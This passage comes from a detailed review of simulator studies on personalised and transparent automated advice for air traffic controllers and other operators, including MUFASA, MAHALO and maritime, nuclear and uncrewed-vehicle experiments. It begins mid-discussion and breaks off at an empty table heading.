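Busy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as personalisation did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busier scenes and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate may partly reflect less checking, so a designer can't tell from the rate alone whether controllers thought the advice was good.

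The team also varied what happened when a controller did not respond to an advisory within 15 seconds. In some runs the system dropped the advisory (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), and in others it carried out the advisory (level 6). The rule made no measurable difference, but controllers seldom let the time run out, so the rule rarely took effect.

### Personal style or better solutions

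The experiment compared controllers' own solutions with contrasting ones, so a difference in acceptance could reflect the quality of the solutions rather than personal style. Suppose that 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict by turning one aircraft behind the other, and four turn it in front. The 12 would receive the popular solution as their "own" advisory and the unpopular one as a colleague's, and the other four would receive the reverse. The popular solution would then make up three-quarters of the "own" advisories but only one-quarter of the colleagues'. If it were also the better solution, controllers would accept more of their "own" advisories even if they had no personal style.

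Westin acknowledges that the geometry of every planned conflict favoured some solutions over others, for instance because they needed a smaller detour. Testing advisories that showed each conflict's most popular solution as well would have revealed whether controllers preferred advice that matched their own style or the solution most controllers favoured. Without that test, MUFASA is good evidence that controllers prefer their own solution to a contrasting one, but weaker evidence that an adviser has to learn each person's style.

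### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The team was most surprised by how often controllers rejected their own solutions when these were replayed to them. Westin's thesis reports 64 rejections among the 256 replayed solutions, or 25%. TU Delft's project page on the follow-up, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61, or 23.8%.

Inconsistency could explain some of the controllers' rejections of their own past solutions, since a controller who turned an aircraft right in the first week might prefer a left turn in the last. A rough calculation suggests that it was not the only cause. Controllers rejected about 43% of their colleagues' solutions. If they rejected their own past solutions at the same rate whenever they no longer preferred them, and accepted all the others, they would have to have changed their minds in about 58% of cases to reject 25% overall. That percentage would be lower if some colleagues'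 solutions happened to match what the controller wanted that day, but controllers would still have to have been very inconsistent.

The response options probably contributed to the rejections. Controllers could only accept or reject an advisory, so a controller who wanted to turn an aircraft 20 degrees could not adjust a replay of their earlier 15-degree turn. The instructions may also have contributed. The team told participants that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred.

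Some of the advisories were also less personal than exact replays. Westin and colleagues disclosed in 2015 that MUFASA had used both exact copies and averages of a controller's repeated solutions. An average is not meaningful when the solutions differ in kind, such as when a controller directed an aircraft in front of another twice and behind it twice.

### Testing for consistency in 2015

The follow-up examined three possible reasons for the rejections: inconsistency, distrust of automation and an unclear display. The 14 Swedish participants were five experienced controllers and nine trainees who had finished their basic course. Each solved the same right-angle conflict four times without advice, in scenes disguised by rotation and mixed with others.

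Whether a participant counted as consistent depended on how the researchers described the solution. They tried four descriptions:

| What the researchers compared | What they found among the 14 participants |
|---|---|
| The aircraft moved and the direction of its turn | Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right |
| Whether one or both aircraft moved | Four tended to move both |
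| Which aircraft ended up behind the other | Seven consistently sent A behind B, and one sent B behind A |
| Whether the aircraft they moved first went behind or in front | Seven consistently chose behind, four chose in front and three were evenly split |

The way a developer describes solutions affects which ones a model treats as the same. In the example of aircraft A flying north and B flying west, a right turn by A takes it behind B, and a right turn by B takes it in front of A. Both turns leave A behind B, so a model that learns which aircraft ends up behind will classify them as the same solution. It will classify them as opposites if it instead learns whether the aircraft the controller moves passes in front or behind.

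Ten participants solved the conflict the same way all four times under at least one description, and everyone did so at least three times out of four. The second result is weaker evidence of consistency, because someone choosing between "behind" and "in front" by coin toss would make the same choice at least three times in four 62.5% of the time. On the last description in the table, about nine of 14 people tossing coins would be this consistent, compared with 11 of the participants. The evidence is stronger for the experienced controllers. All five were this consistent, which would happen only about one time in ten by coin toss.

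Participants were also poor at predicting their own choices. Seven regularly sent aircraft A behind B, but when asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody gave that answer, and four said they would send B behind A. A personal model built from a questionnaire could easily predict the opposite of what the person does. Participants' ratings of their own consistency correlated moderately with their behaviour (0.49), so they did have some idea of how consistent they were.

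Westin later reanalysed the unaided solutions from all his experiments and found that controllers were no more consistent when a conflict's geometry favoured one solution than when it did not. This makes it harder to attribute their inconsistency to conflicts in which every option looked equally good.

### Trainees, experienced controllers and the "human" label

When the participants returned two weeks later, the researchers gave them advice in each participant's own style or a contrasting one. They based each personal advisory on the participant's most consistent pattern, not on an exact replay. The nine trainees accepted 14 of the 18 personal advisories (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7%), a difference of only two advisories.

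Westin and colleagues overstated this result when they described it as replicating MUFASA, because the difference was not statistically significant. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, a separate paper on the nine trainees, also reports that it was not significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the benefit of personalisation runs from −18 to +40 percentage points, which includes both MUFASA's 18-point gain and no gain.

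The trainees used the heading-band and triangle versions of the solution space diagram. They found the triangles more cluttered but better for understanding a solution, and they seemed to use speed changes more often with them. The version made no difference to acceptance of the advisories. The researchers had recorded the trainees' own solutions with the heading band, so some "personal" advisories may not have matched what a trainee would do with the triangles.

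The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, and the one they rejected was in the style of the controller who rejected it. Because they accepted almost everything, the study could not detect an effect of personalisation in this group. Two of the controllers reported accepting advisories they disagreed with, and one participant commented that there had been no reason to distrust the advice. Participants knew that every advisory was safe, so accepting everything was a reasonable way to get through the session, but it would be dangerous in real operations.

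For these five controllers, the researchers also labelled some advice as coming from another controller and some as coming from automation, although both sets were built in the same way. The controllers accepted both at nearly the same rate. In a later questionnaire, they rated the "human" advice as slightly safer, slightly more efficient, and more like what they would have done themselves. The preference was largest on this last question, at 19% towards the human end of the scale. Two of the five gave neutral answers throughout, so the result comes from three people. Questionnaires that ask controllers how similar an advisory is to their own solution still call for caution, because the answer may depend on where the controllers think the advisory came from.

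### How MAHALO compared three kinds of advice

MAHALO was larger and used advice from computer models. Thirty-four controllers took part, and Westin and colleagues analysed data from 32 of them, excluding two whose records were faulty. The 18 in Italy had an average of 21 years' experience and the 14 in Sweden about 17, far more than the Irish controllers in MUFASA had. The Swedish sessions took place in Malmö in March and April 2022, according to MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022).

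The controllers first worked without advice, solving the 36 conflicts that supplied the training data. Those in Sweden returned four weeks later and those in Italy six weeks later. This time, an automated agent handled the routine work, such as handovers and climb clearances, while the controller supervised it. In each run the agent proposed a new heading for one aircraft in a conflict.

The team used two of the original conflicts, one with flight paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134. Both would have ended in a collision if nobody had acted. Every controller saw each conflict nine times, once for each combination of three kinds of advice (personal, group and optimised) and three displays. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added a solution space diagram, and the third also added a short text that included the separation the advice was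 meant to achieve.

Controllers had more choice than in MUFASA. The table shows how they could respond to an advisory to turn aircraft A 15 degrees to the right.

| Response | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Use the advisory as it is | A turns 15 degrees right |
| Nudge | Keep the direction but alter the size of the turn | A turns 20 degrees right |
| Adjust | Turn the same aircraft the other way | A turns 15 degrees left |
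| Change | Give the same aircraft a new level instead | A descends 1,000 feet |
| Reject (Sweden only) | Discard the advisory, which also allows the controller to move the other aircraft | B turns right |

Westin and colleagues ranked these responses from most to least accepting. After each response, the simulation paused while the controller rated how much they agreed with the advisory, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it. Controllers rated their workload at the end of the run. The researchers also recorded the response time and how much the controller had changed the planned separation.

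The Italian controllers had no reject button, so they could not move the other aircraft even if they thought that was the better choice. The team therefore analysed the two countries separately, and their acceptance figures are not directly comparable.

### Results by country and conflict

Personal advice did best in some cases and optimised advice in others.

| Country and conflict | Separation targeted by the optimised advice | Agreement ratings | Usual response |
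|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Optimised advice rated above personal and group | Accepted optimised advice, nudged the others |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised advice rated above group | Accepted personal advice, often nudged optimised, nudged or adjusted group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Personal and group advice rated above optimised | Accepted personal and group advice, often nudged or adjusted optimised |

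In agreement ratings, personal advice scored higher than optimised advice in one case, lower in one and the same in two. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project summary on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, describes the effects as "not in a uniform direction".

In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice. They changed its planned separation by only 0.54 miles on average, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal advice. But they also rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution, so the personal models had apparently failed to capture what they wanted. The result isn't evidence against the theory of strategic conformance, because it can't show whether these controllers prefer personalised advice.

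This failure is understandable, because most controllers had varied a lot across the six solutions used to build each personal advisory. The format of the advice was also a limitation, since every advisory moved only one aircraft. CORDIS points out that this did not suit controllers who prefer to turn both slightly. Four of the 14 participants in the 2015 study tended to move both aircraft, so this preference may be fairly common. More data would not have helped the model match it in a single-turn advisory.

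The similarity ratings are not good evidence for the theory either. Controllers gave them at the same time as the agreement ratings, and a controller who likes an advisory may say that it is what they would have done. The 2015 label experiment gives some reason to suspect this, since participants thought advice was more like their own when they believed a person had produced it.

Personalisation had few effects on the other measures. Swedish controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice in the 68-degree conflict, but response times did not differ significantly in the other three cases. Workload differed significantly only in the Italian 134-degree conflict, although the SESAR Joint Undertaking credits the project with finding reduced workload. In that conflict, workload ratings rose as the advice became less personal, but no two types of advice differed significantly from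 each other.

### Why the optimised advice did better in Italy

In Italy the optimised advice came early and called for a turn of only about 15 degrees, while in Sweden it came late and aimed for a much wider gap between aircraft. An early, small turn is likely to please controllers whatever their style, but they may dislike a late advisory for a wide detour as much for its timing as for its distance.

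Country, timing, separation and the available responses all changed together, so the results can't show which of them mattered. Westin and colleagues consider separation the most likely explanation. To explore this, they split the controllers in half for each conflict, based on how close each controller's usual separation was to the target of the optimised advice.

The half with closer preferences generally responded better. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the most detailed display, half of this group left the planned separation unchanged or almost unchanged, while the median change in the other group was 2.57 miles. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict with the same display, the median changes were 1.05 and 3.24 miles respectively. Both Swedish groups reduced the separation, so even the controllers who usually left wide margins tended to find 10.5 miles excessive.

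This is the most useful pattern in the data, but it comes from an analysis the researchers devised after noticing that controllers seemed to fall into two groups. The split also sometimes separated controllers with very similar averages. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, a controller who averaged 1.0 miles from the target could be in one group and a controller who averaged 1.1 miles in the other.

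The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and conflict allow 84 comparisons between the halves, and about four would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, ten of which favour the group with closer preferences. That is more than would be expected by chance, but the measures overlap, because a controller who dislikes an advisory will probably change it, disagree with it and rate it as unfamiliar. The general pattern is therefore more credible than any single result.

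### What the three displays changed

More information had no significant overall effect on controllers' responses. The trend was towards worse responses, contrary to the team's expectation but consistent with the warning in guideline 3.3 that transparency may lower acceptance.

Because the experiment repeated its conflicts, each controller saw the same advisory three times, once with each display. This may have hidden a benefit of the full explanation, since a controller who saw it first could remember the reasons when the advisory came back as a plain line. Giving each display to different controllers would avoid this problem but would need many more people.

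The controllers also needed little explanation of the advice. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, when the screen showed only a line, the middle half of their ratings for understanding the personal advice lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. The optimised advice scored equally well. Experienced controllers can usually see why an aircraft should turn to avoid one other aircraft. They might need more help with an advisory that delays a turn because of a third aircraft outside the sector, but the trials did not include any advisories like this.

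### Do the guidelines follow from the results?

The MAHALO team based its advice on personalisation mainly on these trials, and some of its guidelines have much better support than others.

If Cocchioni and colleagues are right in guideline 2.4 that personalised systems need less transparency, extra information should help more with optimised advice than with personal advice. The display's effect on agreement depended significantly on the kind of advice in only one of the four cases, the Italian 134-degree conflict. There, extra information lowered agreement with both personal and optimised advice, and raised it only for group advice.

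The guideline therefore does not follow from the data. Controllers may well have needed little explanation for a familiar turn in a simple conflict, but they understood the unfamiliar turns almost as easily. Each analysis also had 14 or 18 people, so the absence of a significant effect is weak evidence that transparency makes no difference.

According to guideline 2.7, modelling advice on the group does not improve acceptance or agreement. This is true compared with personal advice, which group advice never significantly outperformed on either measure, but not compared with optimised advice. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, controllers agreed more with group advice than with optimised advice, and with the most detailed display they also accepted it significantly more readily.

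The Swedish group model did not clearly represent its group, because 56% of the solutions it learned from came from the Italian sessions. If Italian and Swedish controllers learn different habits, the model gave Swedish controllers advice based mostly on Italian habits. A fairer test would use a model trained only on colleagues from the same centre.

Group models have a more basic weakness when controllers disagree. Suppose four of ten controllers turn aircraft A right, three turn it left and three move aircraft B instead. A model that picks the most common solution will recommend the right turn, which six of the ten would not have chosen. Where nearly everyone agrees, a group model would suit almost all of them and need far less data than ten personal models. The value of group advice therefore depends on the type of conflict, which guideline 2.7 does not account for.

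Guideline 2.6, that controllers are more likely to accept personalised advice, has good support from MUFASA and mixed support from MAHALO. Guideline 2.3, which recommends adapting the target separation, is the best supported, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody varied the separation while keeping the aircraft, the direction and the timing the same.

### Research since 2022

All three studies are several years old, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated their comparison with a better personal model. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (Renkhoff, Ternus and Guleria, August 2025) reviews the available methods and describes challenges that remain unresolved. It also discusses how to balance personalised advice against efficient traffic. The 2025 assessments of Hawk and Falcon measured how well the agents controlled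 traffic by themselves, so they provide no evidence on how controllers respond to advice.

Newer systems allow a cleaner experiment. Westin and colleagues proposed in 2022 that controllers could tune an optimised adviser, and considered separation the most promising setting. The adjustable weight in Zou and colleagues' path-planning method is one way to do this. Researchers could show controllers a turn in the same direction at the same moment and vary only its size, so that it produced the controller's usual separation, a colleague's or a fixed 7 miles. If controllers accepted the fixed 7 miles as readily as their own margin, a centre could skip personalising separation.

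## Simulator experiments on transparent advice

Operators who see more of an automated system's reasoning usually understand it better, and in several experiments they accepted more of its good advice. There is much less evidence that they reject more of its bad advice. The benefit depends on what the extra information is about, where it appears on the screen and how long the operator has to read it. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear simulators, ship navigation and military tasks in laboratories. In air traffic control, the European project MAHALO found no significant overall effect of transparency on controllers' responses, and two other European projects relied largely on what controllers said.

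### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers have credited transparency with five different benefits, and a display can produce one without the others.

| Outcome | What it means for aircraft A and B | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The controller knows why the system chose 15 degrees right | Ratings, or questions about the system's reasoning |
| Acceptance | The controller uses the advised turn | Share of all advisories accepted |
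| Correct acceptance and rejection | The controller accepts a safe turn of 15 degrees and rejects one of 10, which leaves only 4.9 miles | Share of good advisories accepted and of bad ones rejected |
| Workload | The controller needs little effort to judge the turn | Rating scales, eye movements, performance on a second task |
| Situation awareness | The controller knows where A, B and the surrounding traffic will be in a few minutes | Questions during a pause, or self-ratings |

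A clear explanation can improve understanding and still do harm. Suppose an adviser overlooks a third aircraft and explains that a right turn will take aircraft A 7 miles behind aircraft B. The controller understands the reason but may accept a dangerous turn because the explanation omits the third aircraft.

Results also depend on how researchers measure situation awareness. They can pause the simulation and ask operators questions about it, or they can ask operators to rate their own awareness. Operators who have missed something don't know to lower their rating. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment that used both methods, and only the questions showed a benefit from transparency.

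### Automatic devices inside a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants contain many small automatic devices. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list the main kinds. Some block unsafe actions, some hold a temperature or pressure steady, some keep values within set limits, and some switch groups of components on or off in sequence. These devices can hide a fault from the operators, for example when a pump keeps a leaking tank full.

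*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on whether showing operators more of the automation's activity helps. Licensed operating crews worked in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant. In the first two experiments, they ran the plant themselves and dealt with disturbances. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected, and separate screens gave details of individual devices. The second experiment also tested spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

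With the transparent displays, operators responded faster to minor and major disturbances. They detected more deviations in the plant and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated the work as less complex, and the researchers used these ratings as a measure of workload.

The effect on situation awareness was less consistent. In the first experiment, the system showed operators which equipment had failed but not why, and their ratings of their own awareness did not change. In the second, these ratings were higher when spoken messages gave both the failure and its cause than when they gave only the failure or when there were no messages. An operator who hears only that a pump has stopped still has to find out whether the pump, its power supply or a protective device is responsible.

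### An agent that ran the start-up

In the third experiment, software took over the written procedures and started the plant from cold, while the operators monitored it and stepped in when something interrupted it. With the less transparent version, they had to work out what the software was doing from the plant's temperatures, pressures and other readings. The transparent version added separate displays showing the current part of the sequence, any alerts, and lists of upcoming and past actions.

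These displays did not improve situation awareness, workload, goal achievement or the operators' ratings of their own performance. Operators with the extra displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can make up for the hidden influence of small devices, but designers should not assume it will do the same for an agent that carries out procedures. To explain the difference, van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that having to monitor the plant and the agent at once may have exceeded the operators' capacity, and that the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. The drop in detected deviations fits this explanation, because deviations appear in the plant's readings, not in the agent's list of actions.

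There may also have been little for the displays to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2009 trial that closely matches this experiment. They expected operators to lose track of a plant that was running itself, a common prediction about automation. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this prediction to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when operators had lost track and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

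Compared with the first two experiments, the third gave the automation more to do and the operators less, and it put the new information on separate screens instead of next to the components. The results therefore can't show whether transparency fails for agents in general or only when operators have to look elsewhere for it. A fairer comparison would show the same agent's next action beside the valve or pump it was about to operate.

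None of the three experiments tested an adviser in the strict sense, because the automation acted by itself. Operators have much more reason to read about each step before it happens if they must approve it than if they are watching a sequence that normally runs well.

### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

Ship navigation is closer to air traffic control, because navigators also judge which turn will keep two moving craft apart. Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the Norwegian ship classification company DNV, studied what people should see when supervising a ship that avoids collisions by itself. For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they use, then developed displays in workshops with five.

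In *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023), van de Merwe explains that he chose what to display by asking what the supervisor needs from each of the four stages of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues had described. This produced four layers of information: the objects the system has detected, its picture of the risks, its planned actions and its progress in carrying them out.

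van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested the displays on 34 navigators. The participants interpreted what the system was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The displays had four levels of transparency, which varied how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

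More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally made the task harder whatever the display showed, but the more transparent displays cancelled out its effect on comprehension questions, so navigators understood the system's reasoning even in difficult traffic.

The test almost guaranteed some of this gain, since navigators can hardly answer questions about reasoning that the display leaves out. The experiment is good evidence that the displays communicated what they were meant to. It does not show that navigators would have stopped a bad manoeuvre, because participants did not have to decide whether to let the system carry on.

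Despite the improvement, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning, and the researchers warn that the approach should be applied to urgent tasks only with care. The same delay matters more in the air than at sea. Aircraft A and B close on each other at about 11 miles a minute, so they get almost 2 miles closer during ten seconds of reading.

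Later maritime work has focused on when to show information as well as how much. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe actions by supervisors of autonomous ships cluster around handovers and emergencies. They propose a display that estimates the operator's state in real time and adapts its explanations to it. This could spare a busy navigator unnecessary detail. But a display that cuts information whenever workload rises could also remove it during handovers and emergencies, when supervisors most need to know what the system has been doing.

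### Explaining the rule or changing the advice

Another ship experiment shows how easily transparency can be confused with conformance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg used a simulated collision-avoidance task with a decision aid called Caskade. In an earlier experiment, people did better when they followed the aid, but they often ignored it when it advised a left turn in front of the other ship, which contradicted their instructions to turn right and pass behind.

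The researchers then built that rule into the aid's algorithm and the task's scoring, and told participants they had done so. In both new experiments, participants followed the aid substantially more often than in the earlier experiment.

The instructions had become more transparent, but the aid had also become more likely to recommend what people already thought was right. The theory of strategic conformance would predict the same increase even if participants had received no explanation. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to give everyone the new algorithm and explain it to only half of them.

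The result is still useful for designers of air traffic advisers. Participants received the explanation before the task, so they did not have to read it while another ship was approaching. Training could likewise explain in advance any rule that applies to every advisory.

### Seventeen earlier experiments

van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments from 2000 to the start of 2021 that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical work. Of 1,575 papers, 17 met their criteria, and the oldest dated from 2014. They grouped the studies by what the participants had to do.

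| Participant's role | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Three found that people judged proposals more accurately | No change | Only one study measured it, with mixed results |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better, but worse for detecting deviations in the nuclear start-up | Mostly lower or unchanged, higher in one study | Better or unchanged |
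| Monitor only | 6 | Little evidence, since participants had little to do | Mixed | Mixed |

The first row covers air traffic controllers working with an adviser, and it has the most favourable results. In one of the six studies, participants acted as controllers and accepted or rejected advisories, and transparency reduced the number of separation conflicts. With more transparency, responses were faster in two of the six studies, slower in one and unchanged in another.

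Airline pilots choosing where to divert flights checked the system's proposals less when the display was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the display shows what they would have looked up, but it is risky if they also stop checking facts the display doesn't show.

Twelve of the 17 studies used people without professional experience of the task, mostly students, and about half had a military setting. Each study had between 10 and 176 participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because some of the papers reported very few numerical results.

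The experiments also tested quite different displays under the same name. Eight of the 17 used Chen and colleagues' three-level model. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe examined tests of that model and found that researchers applied its levels inconsistently, sometimes within a single design. Performance did not always improve from one level to the next, and the effects on workload were mostly weak. They judged it premature to treat the model as validated. A particular display can still be useful even if adding "level 2" has no predictable effect.

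### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A group of Australian researchers has measured correct acceptance and correct rejection separately in a series of laboratory experiments. The most detailed paper is *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft.

The 131 participants were students who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, each with a percentage weight. Conditions on the map, such as rain, could change the figures. Software called the Recommender advised one vehicle, and participants had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or take the other. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and participants learned after each mission whether it had been.

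Everyone used both displays, for 100 missions each. The simpler one showed how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The transparent one also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor, the conditions it had included and the figures it had calculated. If the Recommender had left out some rain, the symbol for rain was missing from its graph. Some correct recommendations contained small mistakes that didn't affect the choice, so participants could not simply reject every recommendation that contained an error.

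The table lists the effects of the transparent display. Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in a result is associated with the display, after excluding variation from other known sources. By the usual convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| Outcome | Effect of the transparent display | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | More | 0.34 |
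| Bad advice rejected | No significant change | – |
| Ability to tell good advice from bad | Better | 0.16 |
| Tendency to agree with the Recommender | Stronger | 0.18 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | Shorter | 0.09 |
| Workload | Lower | 0.07 |
| Trust | Higher | 0.05 |

The second and third rows seem to contradict each other. The explanation lies in how researchers calculate the ability to tell good advice from bad. Let H be the share of good advice a person accepts and F the share of bad advice the person accepts. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are then:

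d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means the person separates good advice from bad more clearly, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. Suppose people accept 88% of good advice with a simple display and 94% with a transparent one, but accept 30% of bad advice with both. With the transparent display, d′ rises from 1.70 to 2.08 and c moves from −0.33 to −0.52, although people reject no more bad advice than before.

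The 88% and 94% come from an earlier experiment by the same group, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff et al., 2023), while the 30% is invented. In that experiment too, transparency had no significant overall effect on how often people rejected bad advice. It mainly stopped people from rejecting good advice when they knew the system was less reliable. With the more transparent display, people rejected less of the bad advice from a highly reliable system than from a less reliable one (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations), presumably because they did not examine its advice as closely.

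A single accuracy score for an air traffic adviser doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, which have very different consequences. A controller who rejects a good turn and chooses another safe one loses a little time or distance, but accepting a turn that ignores a third aircraft may lead to a loss of separation.

The lack of improvement in the 2024 experiment is more striking because the errors were visible on the transparent display. Many of them were omissions, and a missing symbol is probably harder to notice than a wrong one. Participants had to compare the graph with the map to see that the Recommender had left out the rain. A controller would face the same difficulty if an explanation included aircraft B but left out aircraft C. It might help to mark on the radar screen every aircraft the adviser had considered, so that an unmarked one stood out.

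Other experiments with uncrewed vehicles had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two in which transparency made people more likely to agree with the advice. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent display rejected bad advice less often and became worse at telling good advice from bad. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but it led people to check the automation less. On high-risk missions, people checked more and rejected more of the bad advice, but their workload was higher.

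*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment that let people choose their own level of transparency. In planning it, the researchers put the effect of transparency on accuracy in their earlier work at 0.43 standard deviations. That is a moderate benefit, but it comes from students who practised briefly and had only one task.

### Telling the operator how confident the system is

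The 2024 experiment also tested whether an adviser should state its confidence. About half of the participants saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had told them meant 90% and 60%. Overall, these participants did no better than those who saw no label.

Participants did pay attention to the confidence label. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the transparent display and find the error. In that case, the label would have helped more with the transparent display than with the simple one, but it did not.

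The confidence label was hard to use because even low-confidence advice was worth accepting if a person couldn't check it. There were only two options, and the advice was still right 60% of the time. High- and low-confidence missions were equally common, so someone who accepted all the high-confidence advice and rejected the rest would be right in about 65% of missions, compared with 75% for someone who accepted everything.

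In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing, pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was a good strategy, which some pilots used. A confidence label can therefore work as a signal to reject advice when it marks advice that is usually wrong, but otherwise it helps only people who have the time and information to check the advice.

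Controllers would have a further reason to be cautious, because accepting a bad turn is worse than rejecting a good one. A controller with another safe solution in mind could sensibly reject an advisory that had a 60% or even 90% chance of being right. A confidence figure for a turn also needs a clear definition. It might mean the chance that the aircraft stay 5 miles apart or the chance that no better turn exists, and only the first concerns safety.

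Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded warnings had helped in earlier studies where people did a second task at the same time. People with less time to check may depend more on a quick signal. This is plausible for controllers, who listen to pilots while they judge an advisory, but nobody in the 2024 experiment had a second task.

### ARTIMATION's three displays

ARTIMATION compared explanation displays on a conflict-resolution task. Cocchioni and colleagues report that 11 professional controllers and 10 students worked for an hour in a simple simulation, where each conflict solution came with one of three displays.

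| Display | What it showed | How it might look for aircraft A |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Only the chosen solution | A line 15 degrees to the right |
| Heat map | A density map of many possible solutions | The same line, with shading where most of the possible paths lie |
| Storytelling | A guided presentation of the data behind the solution | The conflict with B, then the options, then the chosen turn |

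The team used questionnaires, observation, interviews and physiological measurements such as brain activity. The experts doubted that the displays would help them resolve conflicts better.

The heat map shows at a glance that many solutions lie to the right of A, but not why the adviser preferred one of them. The story explains why, but only step by step. An experienced controller with two aircraft and a few minutes to act may not need either.

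### TAPAS's trials with Spanish staff

TAPAS tested its two advisers with operational staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic service provider, in separate three-day trials that Valle and colleagues reported in 2022. The researchers collected opinions through questionnaires, observation and interviews. They did not compare groups with and without explanations, so the trials can show what staff wanted but not how much it would have improved their decisions.

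The flow managers had the most time, because they were planning the next day's traffic. They used a second screen that showed the solutions, the reasons for each flight's delay and a step-by-step record of how the algorithm arrived at its answer. They found the explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to reach, and felt the tool helped them keep track of the situation. They said they would not consult the step-by-step record in daily work, but thought it would probably be useful for training staff and certifying the system.

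Lack of time can't fully explain this, since nobody had to act within minutes. The managers wanted to know what a solution would do to each sector, how much delay it would save and how many flights it would affect. They couldn't learn any of that from the algorithm's intermediate steps. They also pointed out that they already trusted Eurocontrol's standard program for assigning delays without seeing inside it, because it works.

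The conflict trials put controllers under more pressure. Each controller handled two busy sectors above Madrid, one at a time, with a person playing the pilots and no planning colleague. The team first showed the advice on a secondary screen, then moved it onto the radar screen. The controllers found this very useful because they no longer had to look away from the traffic. Van de Merwe and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the nuclear start-up experiment.

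Controllers said they mainly needed:

- the call signs of the aircraft in conflict
- the time left before the conflict
- the separation at the closest point of approach
- the best solution
- when the aircraft should return to its planned route

A three-dimensional picture of the conflict gave the controllers no useful information beyond what the radar screen showed. They wanted to see one solution by default, with the option to ask for more. The information they wanted for aircraft A would fit in a short label: "B, 5 minutes, 0 miles. Right 15 gives 7.4. Rejoin when clear."

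Controllers tended to accept a solution that resolved the conflict even when they disagreed with it, and most said that more information would not have changed their understanding. Accepting solutions that worked was reasonable, but, as in MUFASA, this tendency makes acceptance a poor measure of whether controllers had checked the advice.

The team also made the system fail while it was acting automatically. In every such run, the controllers noticed and resolved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues recognise that these controllers were experienced and had been controlling traffic by hand until that week. Several controllers warned that years of monitoring would erode the skills they had just used.

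### Which information helped, and for whom

| Information | Who used it | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
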